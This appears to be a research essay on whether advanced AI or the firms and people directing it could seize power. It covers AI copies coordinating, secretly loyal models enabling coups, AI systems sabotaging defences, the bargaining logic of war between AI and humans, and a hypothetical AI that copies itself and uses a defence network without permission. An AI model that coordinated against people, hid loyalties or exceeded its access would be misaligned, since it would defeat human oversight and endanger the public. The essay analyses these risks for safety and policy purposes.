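To take over other industries, a firm would also need AI workers that nobody else could rent or copy. If five developers sell similar ones, a mining company can hire them and keep its mines. The firm most likely to succeed is therefore an AI developer that keeps its best models for itself. Its advantage would come more from the technology it withheld than from its size.

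The firm would then have to buy or outbuild everyone else. If it started with 1% of the economy and grew 20% a year relative to the rest, it would take about 25 years to reach half. If it doubled each year relative to the rest, it would take less than seven. Either pace would give a government time to tax it, break it up or block its purchases.

The government might prefer to help AI companies grow. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an "AI black hole" that begins when governments, desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals, exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The exemptions make it easier for these companies to buy other businesses, and they take over industries such as energy and logistics before becoming part of the security state. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic. It depends on how hard the leading models are to match,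 because if rivals can catch up cheaply, the favoured companies have little to offer that others don't.

A few large firms dominating each industry is much more plausible than one firm dominating all of them. Four firms in each of 200 industries would be 800 firms, none close to dominating the world. But if each had replaced its managers with copies of one AI that answered to head office, a few thousand directors could control decisions that millions of people make today. Those directors would have more money for lobbying and far fewer employees who could refuse an order or tell the public about it.

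## Whether billions of AI copies act as one

Suppose a million firms each run 1,000 instances of the same developer's AI model. That makes a billion AI workers, but the number of separate actors depends on how one counts.

| What counts as one actor | Number of actors |
|---|---|
| Each firm that gives the AI its orders | 1,000,000 |
| Each running instance | 1,000,000,000 |
| Each set of trained parameters | 1 |

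If 10,000 of the firms train the model further on their own data, the number of versions rises to 10,001. All those versions still descend from one original, and the same developer will probably build the replacement.

Power stays about as divided as the firms are if the AI instances do what their firms want, but if the instances share aims of their own, they are in effect a single actor working across a million firms.

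### Counting by aims

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the right way to count AI systems depends on what the systems are trying to achieve. They imagine a household in 2030 that asks Claude to speed up its internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with AI systems from several other companies, and the group ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. A court that wanted to deter the AI would have to decide whether it was dealing with eighteen Claudes, one Claude or the whole group.

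Their other example is identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame, and only punishing both will deter them. For deterrence, the twins are two actors in the first case and one in the second.

The same test applies to copies of an AI. One copy might sell timber for a sawmill while another buys it for a furniture maker. If each wants a good price for its own client, they are opponents. Philosophers call such aims indexical, meaning that they are achieved only if the agent itself achieves them. For example, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend does it. But if both copies want more computing power for their model, and neither cares which of them gets it, they are one actor,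 even though they represent both the buyer and the seller.

These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside, because two copies can behave alike while pursuing different aims. Arbel and colleagues want the law to make AI agents work through "algorithmic corporations", which people would own and AI systems would run. An AI manager would share control only with systems with the same aims, since others might waste the corporation's money. Corporations that chose badly would go bankrupt, so each remaining corporation would end up with one consistent set of aims.

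This would make the actors easier to count. It would also reward AI systems for finding others with the same aims and pooling their resources, which is worrying if those aims conflict with people's.

### Why copies might stay separate

Barnett's historical comparisons suggest that no single agent is likely to dominate. Barnett also doubts that AI systems would unite, because competing developers train different models and customers adapt them in different ways. Even among exact copies, each might have aims centered on itself, such as its own survival, rather than a shared goal.

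Barnett also thinks people forget how much work a conspiracy takes. A billion copies of a future GPT-7 would have to agree on a plan, divide up the tasks, avoid discovery and keep control afterwards. Some writers expect AI systems that reason alike to cooperate without talking, because each could predict what the others would choose. Barnett answers that predicting choices is easy compared with getting many workers to combine their efforts without waste.

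He expects AI systems to get better at this gradually. Their power would then merge in visible steps, and people could stop if the danger grew too great. He thinks that people will probably hand over control of the world when AI systems coordinate only modestly better than humans do, and that any later merger will be a problem for our smarter descendants.

Teams of today's AI agents still waste much of their effort, which supports the first part of this argument. The second part is weaker because firms want AI workers that cooperate well, so every improvement will be profitable, and a firm that refused it would fall behind. Gradual progress could also be quick. Hacking ability jumped between two successive OpenAI models, and coordination might too.

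Barnett's point about separate training also depends on how many developers supply the market. If five supply everyone, there are five main families of AI, however many firms use them. Those families may be related, because developers train on one another's outputs. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found signs that text from Claude may be heavily represented in the training data of OpenAI's models.

### Why copies might join together

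Holden Karnofsky makes the opposing case in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

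There could be far fewer AI agents if they reason at length, since each would need more computing power. But even a tenth as many would be a large workforce, and firms around the world would be adding more.

Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI and would keep one another in check. He answers that this wouldn't help if the AI systems had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate against them. The outcome would then depend on the combined strength of the AI systems compared with that of all people. He assumes the AI systems would be willing to cooperate, so his essay addresses what they could do if they united but gives little reason to think they would.

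People who replied to Barnett online suggested that if AI systems could win by acting together, they might prefer to divide the world's resources among themselves instead of leaving most of them to humans. For example, if 1,000 AI systems shared a tenth of world output equally, each would have ten times as much if they took all of it and shared that equally.

Barnett replied that he saw no reason for AI systems to form a coalition against people. A bank's AI might gain more by siding with the bank's owners than with a rival bank's AI. Members of such a coalition would also have to trust one another after they won, because a majority could then exclude the rest, as with Davidson's 100 owners of the economy. But Barnett takes seriously the possibility that AI systems might share a grievance, and suggests giving them legal rights to reduce it.

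Copies of one model would stay united more easily, because a developer can give millions of them the same training at once. That changes the risk even if a revolt is very unlikely. Suppose each of a billion copies has a one-in-a-million chance of turning against its owner. If the copies decide independently, about 1,000 will turn, and people will notice the problem and deal with it. If they all decide alike, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all billion will turn, and otherwise none will. The average number of rebels is 1,000 in both cases, but in the second there might be no small revolts to serve as a warning.

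Sameness also has an advantage. Unlike an employer of a billion people, a developer can learn something about every copy by testing one thoroughly, and can correct a fault in all of them with one update.

One reader of Karnofsky's essay asked how AI systems with different owners would know whom to trust. If the systems planned by email, a human investigator could pose as an AI and ask to join. If they had tools for checking one another's real aims, their owners could use the same tools. This is a strong objection to a secret alliance between unrelated models. It is weaker for copies of one model, which might guess one another's aims from their own, though they would still have to recognise each other.

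### How models treat their own copies

Models are not very good at recognising their own writing so far. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews three earlier studies. One found that models could sometimes tell their own writing from that of other models and people, and could become very good at it with training. Models that recognised their own writing also tended to prefer it. Another found no consistent ability, because models picked whichever answer seemed best. The third had mixed results.

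*Know Thyself?* found that most models failed to recognise their own text. They tended to credit good writing to a few famous model families, regardless of its source. GPT-5 sometimes treated "gpt-5" as a made-up name.

Models may have some preference for themselves, even when they misidentify which model they are. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured the name of whichever model they identified as. Anyone who writes a model's instructions can change that identity, so this preference would be a poor basis for a lasting alliance.

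*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested how models treat an opponent they believe to be a copy of themselves. Two models played 20 rounds of a game. In each round, each received 10 points and chose how many to put in a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally.

A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so a selfish player should keep everything. If both do that, each ends the round with 10 points. But a player certain that its opponent would make the same choice should contribute all 10, because both would then end with 16. Copies that reasoned this way would cooperate fully even if their owners had told them to be selfish.

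Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, for 100 games under each combination of instructions. In some games they told each model that it faced "another AI agent", and in others they told it, falsely, that it faced itself. The table shows how much, in points, the false description changed the average contribution when both players had the same instructions.

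| Instructions | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the common good first | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Rules of the game only | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Maximise your own points | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

The selfish players became more generous towards a supposed copy, but the public-spirited ones became less generous. Long and Teplica aren't sure why. They suspect the models expected an equally clever opponent, which might make a generous player warier.

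The effect was also fragile. When Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models who they were playing, no average changed by more than 1.3 points, and two of the four selfish models gave slightly less to a supposed copy. In a third experiment, four real copies of one model played together. When the models knew they were playing copies, Sonnet 4 with public-spirited instructions gave up to about 2.5 points more per round, a selfish Llama 4 gave less, and GPT-4o showed no clear difference.

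A broader comparison of 25 models in ten games, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), found that some models cooperated more with other models than with copies of themselves, while some did the reverse. Anthropic's leading models always cooperated with an opponent that always cooperated, and cooperated far less with one that never did. An AI that reciprocates with any opponent is not giving its copies special treatment.

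These games were played for points, and no player had an owner to betray. They give little support to the idea that today's models automatically side with their copies. They are less informative about future models, especially if developers train large teams of copies to work together because such teams earn more.

### When copies make the same mistakes

Copies can also act as one without cooperating, and the evidence for this is much stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' wrong answers in two large collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, which is about double the rate expected by chance or higher. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got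 wrong. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so shared errors may persist as AI improves.

A test of Colombian law had a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote among them was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, which was right 90.5% of the time.

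Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because unrelated models can give the same wrong answer when it is a tempting one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how often other models' wrong answers match on the same question, then looking for agreement beyond that.

Shared errors in forecasting could affect many firms at once. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 forecasting questions and measured how closely their errors matched, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The average was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

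If n equally good forecasters have errors that match to degree r, their average forecast is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters.

| Forecasters | Worth at r = 0.2 | Worth at r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

By this measure, a million AI advisers are little more useful than one. The comparison with people is rough. The human figures come from different questions, and any forecasters who miss the same event will share an error.

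A million firms that relied on such advice might all sell the same shares on the same morning without coordinating. That shared mistake could cause a crash, but it wouldn't put AI in charge, because taking power requires different actors to do different things in the right order.

Shared mistakes also give firms a reason to use a mix of models. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that uniform groups settle on an answer too early. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, partly because an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept working on the bacterial theory, which turned out to be right. Singer and Garzino Demo expect varied teams of AI agents to make more discoveries than any single model. If they are right, competition would favour some of the diversity that Barnett expects, although developers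 still put most of their effort into building the best single model.

### A few people commanding many copies

A billion AI copies can act as one if they all obey the same person, even if they have no shared aims of their own. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this could let a handful of people, or even one, seize a country. A leader who could replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI would no longer need their consent.

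The report describes three ways this could happen. In the most open one, institutions replace people with AI systems loyal to a single leader. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution, so a president would struggle to get their help in a coup. But current law might allow the army to build robots that simply follow the president's orders.

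The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might train a model to appear law-abiding while serving that person's interests. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the army might eventually use one. Counting AIs by their trained parameters matters most here, because one corrupted model could put a disloyal worker in each of the million firms.

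The third danger is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might keep for themselves AI that is far better at strategy, hacking and weapons design than anything their opponents have. This requires a large lead over other developers, so it is much less likely while several companies sell models of similar ability.

Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were unhappy with its rule, and it needed their cooperation to run the country. A government with enough capable AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate.

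### Whether a mixture of models would prevent a coup

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that a coup would be harder if AI systems were as varied as people. Davidson replied that it might be enough for 10% to be secretly loyal to the plotters if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. He relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid bloodshed and to end up on the winning side, so a minority can succeed if everyone expects it to.

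Suppose an army's machines run on ten models from ten developers, and one model is corrupt. The other nine protect the government only if loyal officers can still command them or if their developers trained them to resist. But training them to resist is risky, because they would then have to judge for themselves which side was lawful.

Barnett's objection about coordination is weaker here than against a revolt by AI systems. The copies wouldn't have to find or trust one another, because their commander would instruct each one. But the commander would first have to get them into the army and the ministries, and many people could still refuse at that stage. Lawmakers could refuse to buy machines that answered to one person, and rival developers could inspect the models. The claim that plotters would need nobody's consent is true only after others have agreed to the automation.

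Davidson accepts that military coups are very rare in established democracies. He worries more about elected leaders who remove the limits on their power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela, because AI could replace the officials who now slow such leaders down.

Some critics on the forum where Davidson announced the report argued that the best defence is AI that refuses to help anyone seize power, and that even its developer should have no fully obedient version. Others feared that no one could correct an AI with fixed values if its values proved wrong. Another reader warned that politicians who took the danger seriously might respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies.

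One critic questioned whether preventing coups should be a priority. The critic argued that a coup might reduce the total danger if rule by a few people would be much less bad than rule by AI, and if the coup ended the reckless race that makes an AI takeover likely. One reply was that most people would oppose the plotters, so the plotters couldn't rely on them to monitor the AI. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and then hand it over. If the AI had its own aims, it might leave the new ruler in place for as long as a human leader was useful in dealing with other countries.

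## Whether strong actors would trade or conquer

An AI system, a government or a group of AI copies that could overpower everyone else might still choose not to. Barnett expects powerful AI systems to trade and obey the law, much as people do now, even when they are far more powerful than humans. If he is right, a decisive advantage would be less dangerous because its holder would rarely have a good reason to use it.

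### What an attacker would gain

Barnett compares an AI that seizes the world to get what it wants with one that gets rich by working and trading within the law. Seizing the world means war, which the attacker might lose and which destroys things the winner could have used. Barnett accepts that AI systems might one day defeat humanity easily, but he thinks humanity would then be no threat to them and would own little worth stealing, just as Jeff Bezos wouldn't become more powerful by robbing someone on the minimum wage.

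Suppose AI systems own 90% of the world's wealth and people own 10%. If a war would use up 2% of the total, the AI systems would end up with 98% if they won and nothing if they lost, so attacking would raise their expected wealth only if their chance of winning were above about 92%. If people owned just 1% and the war cost 0.2%, the chance would have to be above 99.2%. A small risk of defeat would therefore protect people better as they became relatively poorer, which supports Barnett's view. But as AI systems pulled further ahead, the risk and cost of a war could both fall to almost nothing, and then even 1% would be worth taking.

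Barnett also thinks, like Hanson, that AI systems would protect property rights out of self-interest. Each model will eventually be obsolete, and a model that robbed people of their savings would set an example its successors could follow against it. Barnett compares this to how societies treat the old. Governments don't confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would fear the same treatment later.

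However, a legal system can protect one group and exclude another for a long time, as happened under the European empires. AI systems could likewise respect one another's property but not people's.

### Why rational sides still fight

Barnett's view of war has a long history in political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon imagines two sides dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

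More generally, suppose side A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB, measured as shares of the prize. Both prefer peace if A's share is between

p − cA and p + cB

This assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they usually can, because one side can pay the other for a throne or a holy site. Powell (2006) argues that in disputes over things nobody can divide, the real problem is that the sides can't make believable promises.

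The theory predicts a bargain, but not necessarily a fair one. Suppose A and B are disputing $100, and war would cost B $20. If A's chance of winning rises to 95%, B can expect to win only $5 by fighting, so war would leave B $15 worse off on average than giving up the entire $100. Similarly, people might keep peace with powerful AI systems only by giving up everything in dispute.

Fearon also leaves aside wars in which leaders take the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Robot armies would spare the soldiers, but they would also reduce the losses from war and so leave fewer deals that both sides preferred to fighting.

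Rational sides can still go to war if they disagree about who would win. If both are certain of winning $100, and each values war at $80 after the costs of fighting, no split of the $100 gives $80 to both. They can't settle the disagreement by talking, because each gains by seeming stronger than it is. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without giving away its plans.

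AI would make such mistakes more likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellites can show tanks and data centers but not the software running inside them. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), adds that AI systems and people have no earlier wars against each other to judge their chances by. He expects many people to be overconfident because they will see AI as a tool that could never fight back.

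Goldstein also thinks such a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes stop at a coastline or spare each other's cities, because both sides can recognise the limit and benefit from it. AI systems may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return. He doesn't apply the theory to AI vastly stronger than humanity, because such an AI would lose almost nothing in winning.

The other cause of war is that nobody can enforce a promise to keep the peace. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it. Expecting to deal with each other for years doesn't help, because whoever is shot first can't retaliate.

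In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $60 to either side, and no split of the $100 gives both sides $60. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself, but it leaves less room for a deal when something else goes wrong.

### When power shifts quickly

A fast change in power makes promises especially hard to trust. Suppose two countries dispute a territory that earns $100 billion a year, and a dollar next year is worth 95 cents to them today. All the territory's future income is worth $2 trillion today. Country A is growing more powerful and has a 50% chance of winning a war this year. War would cost country B $200 billion, so fighting now is worth $800 billion to B, which is half of the $2 trillion minus the cost of the war.

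If B waits, A will offer it only enough next year to make fighting not worthwhile. To keep the peace, A can give B at most all of this year's income.

| | Slow rise | Fast rise |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning next year | 51.5% | 80% |
| Value to B of fighting now | $800 billion | $800 billion |
| Most B can get by waiting | $832 billion | $290 billion |

With the slow rise, A can offer B enough each year to keep the peace, and A reaches 80% after 20 years without a war. With the fast rise, B attacks at once. A would promise to keep treating B well, but B knows that A will want better terms once it is stronger. In this example, a rise of slightly more than three percentage points in one year is enough to cause war.

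Fearon's general condition for war is

δ × p₂ − p₁ > cB × (1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning this year and next, δ is today's value of a dollar received next year, and cB is B's cost of war measured in years of the disputed income.

A takeoff lasting months could shift power much faster than this. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives more than even odds that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone built superintelligence. Nobody could then hold it to its earlier promises, so its rivals might attack before it gained that advantage. Barnett's argument about restraint doesn't rule out this war, because the weaker side would start it.

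People and AI systems would have the same difficulty. Goldstein gives the example of a dispute over whether people may switch an AI off. Whoever wins becomes stronger in every later dispute, so neither side can safely compromise.

A rising power can sometimes prevent an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that when a European state gained territory, it was expected to let its neighbours gain some too. A country with the best AI could share chips or models. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests lie detectors for leaders who sign treaties, or AI that refuses to help its own country dominate others. Goldstein would limit how fast AI systems improve. Any of these measures would have to be in place before power shifted, while the rising side still had something to fear.

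### What comparative advantage protects

Barnett's argument would be more reassuring if AI systems always had a reason to buy what people make. Economists often point to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. For example, a robot that is ten times as good as a farmer at producing meals and 120 times as good at making shirts could still gain by trading shirts for the farmer's meals.

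| | Full day on meals | Full day on shirts | Half a day on each, no trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 12 meals | 2 shirts | 6 meals, 1 shirt | 8 meals, 4 shirts |
| Robot | 120 meals | 240 shirts | 60 meals, 120 shirts | 60 meals, 124 shirts |

With trade, the farmer produces only meals and sells four of them to the robot for four shirts. The robot produces four fewer meals and uses the time to make eight more shirts, so both end up better off.

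Now suppose the farmer rents her field, and an AI company offers the landlord the equivalent of ten meals a day to put solar panels on it. To stay, she has to pay the same, which leaves her with two meals a day when she needs three to live. Switching to shirts wouldn't save her, because the two shirts she can make in a day would buy only two meals. Trade still helps her, since she can buy a shirt for one meal instead of spending half a day making it, but she can't earn enough to live on.

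Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that AI workers could multiply faster than the factories and railways they need, so each extra worker would add less output and wages could fall. New technology might keep wages high for many years, but he expects it to reach physical limits eventually. Land and energy would then be scarce, and computer owners might outbid workers for them. He expects people to live on dividends, public payments or charity instead of wages.

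*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives a more hopeful account of wages. It argues that people and AI will never be perfect substitutes and that the owners of AI will spend some of their profits on things people make. Still, it accepts that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that it will pay enough for them to eat.

If the farmer owns the field, she can rent it out for ten meals a day and stop working. But the robot's owner might prefer to take the field, because it is worth ten meals a day, while trading with her saves the robot only four shirts, worth four meals. If taking it required no resources, the owner would lose the trade but still gain six meals a day overall. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's example that Europeans did not necessarily get richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because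 the land could be worth more than the trade.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, extends this argument to energy. If machines surrounded the Sun to collect its light, they would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of it by leaving a gap for the Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, and expects the machines to refuse, as Arnault would.

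The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Earth already receives that sunlight. Blocking it would be more like Arnault taking $77 from a stranger, which is illegal. An AI with even a slight concern for people, or a slight fear of punishment, would also leave the gap because it would give up so little sunlight, but comparative advantage doesn't create either motive.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

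Nuclear weapons can protect a country from a far richer rival, as Sam Winter-Levy told Davidson. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, he and Nikita Lalwani, also of the Carnegie Endowment, described three ways AI might remove that protection. An attacker could find and destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles.

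Submarines are especially hard to find. Radar barely works through seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing even one could be ruinous. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the attempts were independent, it would have only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. To have a 99% chance of destroying all ten, it would need a 99.9% chance against each. But the attempts might not be independent, because a new way of detecting one submarine could reveal them all.

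Missile launchers on trucks are more exposed. AI could search satellite images that human analysts have no time to examine, though countries could respond cheaply with decoys and nets over roads. Hacking the command networks may be the most plausible approach, but an attacker could never rehearse it on the real target.

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than other countries can adapt. If the leader covered the seabed with sensors, rivals would see the work and have time to respond, but they might not know they had become vulnerable if it only got better at analysing data it already had. A sudden burst of software progress therefore threatens deterrence more than years of industrial growth would.

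Even total technological superiority doesn't guarantee political control. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had far better weapons than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still lost. But an attacker that wanted land or energy wouldn't need the population to obey it.

Nuclear weapons also protect only those who have them and their allies, and no company has any. People could hardly use them against AI systems spread through the world's data centers, because the strikes would kill many of the people they were meant to protect.

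### Whether defenders would have advanced AI too

If AI makes attacking easier than defending, a defender has to prepare for every weapon, because an attacker can choose whichever is hardest to stop. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects most of humanity with engineered diseases in 2030 and then triggers them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that this scenario gives the attacker extraordinary technology but leaves everyone else's defences almost unchanged. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the objection and answered it in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

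Buterin thinks cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a simple immune boost by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, which he considers enough to stop even measles. Software developers could use AI to find security flaws in their own code before attackers did. A personal AI could also warn people about manipulation.

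These defences wouldn't have to work perfectly, because an AI that was already powerful might not risk an attack that would probably fail in part. But Buterin accepts that they would work only if the attacker didn't control all the defenders' security systems, couldn't hack them all at once, and didn't control what everyone hears.

Kokotajlo agreed that a real war would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, and that a trustworthy AI could block any particular attack. His main objection was that the scenario contains no trustworthy AI of that quality. In it, the leading systems all have harmful aims, and people would rely on them to design the defences. Another commenter, abramdemski, pointed out that these systems could do a poor job on whichever defence mattered most.

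To catch them, Davidson suggested that a developer ask human experts and the AI separately for the best ideas, then investigate any good idea the AI left out. Kokotajlo doubted that the developer's employees would ever agree on what such an omission proved.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how closely a trustworthy AI would have to follow the leading one. Kokotajlo feared that a six-month gap would be too large, and would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead. Davidson thought six months would matter little if a takeover required years of building. Kokotajlo added that protecting the power grid from hackers wouldn't save France from a huge robot army built in American and Chinese factories.

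Yudkowsky doubted that defences would arrive in time. He asked why, before chatbot-encouraged delusions became a problem, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them.

Lukas Finnveden warned that AI systems with harmful aims might unite against people. Davidson replied that people could reward one of the systems for exposing the others, and could have courts enforce the offer. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, and Thane Ruthenis argued that people couldn't hold a superintelligence to any deal.

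Buterin's argument is strong if at least one developer close to the lead has AI that people can trust. It also adds to the case against merging all AI projects into one. It fails if all the leading systems share a hidden fault, which is possible when developers train them in similar ways.

### How long restraint would last

A company has good reason to behave as long as its government can arrest its managers and cut off its electricity, as does a country to avoid attacking its nuclear rivals as long as some of their weapons would survive. AI systems as a group would need people at least until robots could run power stations and chip factories without human help. If AI systems won a war against people before then, they could be left with nobody to maintain their hardware.

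Explosive growth could shorten all these periods. It would also make good behaviour harder to interpret, because even an AI that planned to attack would have a reason to wait if it expected to be much stronger next year. People who understood this might try to shut the AI down early, and it might attack first to prevent that.

For peace to last, restraint also has to be the better choice every year, because a single successful conquest would end it. If there is a 1% chance each year that some actor tries and succeeds, the chance over 50 years is about 40%. Barnett thinks a violent takeover may be significantly more likely in the very long run. He would leave such problems to smarter descendants, who could solve them only if they still had enough power to do so.

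Voters have the most power while governments still need them, as do weaker countries while a leader in AI still needs their factories. Both could use that power to get things that would keep an attack risky later, such as their own chips, inspectors inside the leading projects and security systems that don't all run on one developer's AI.
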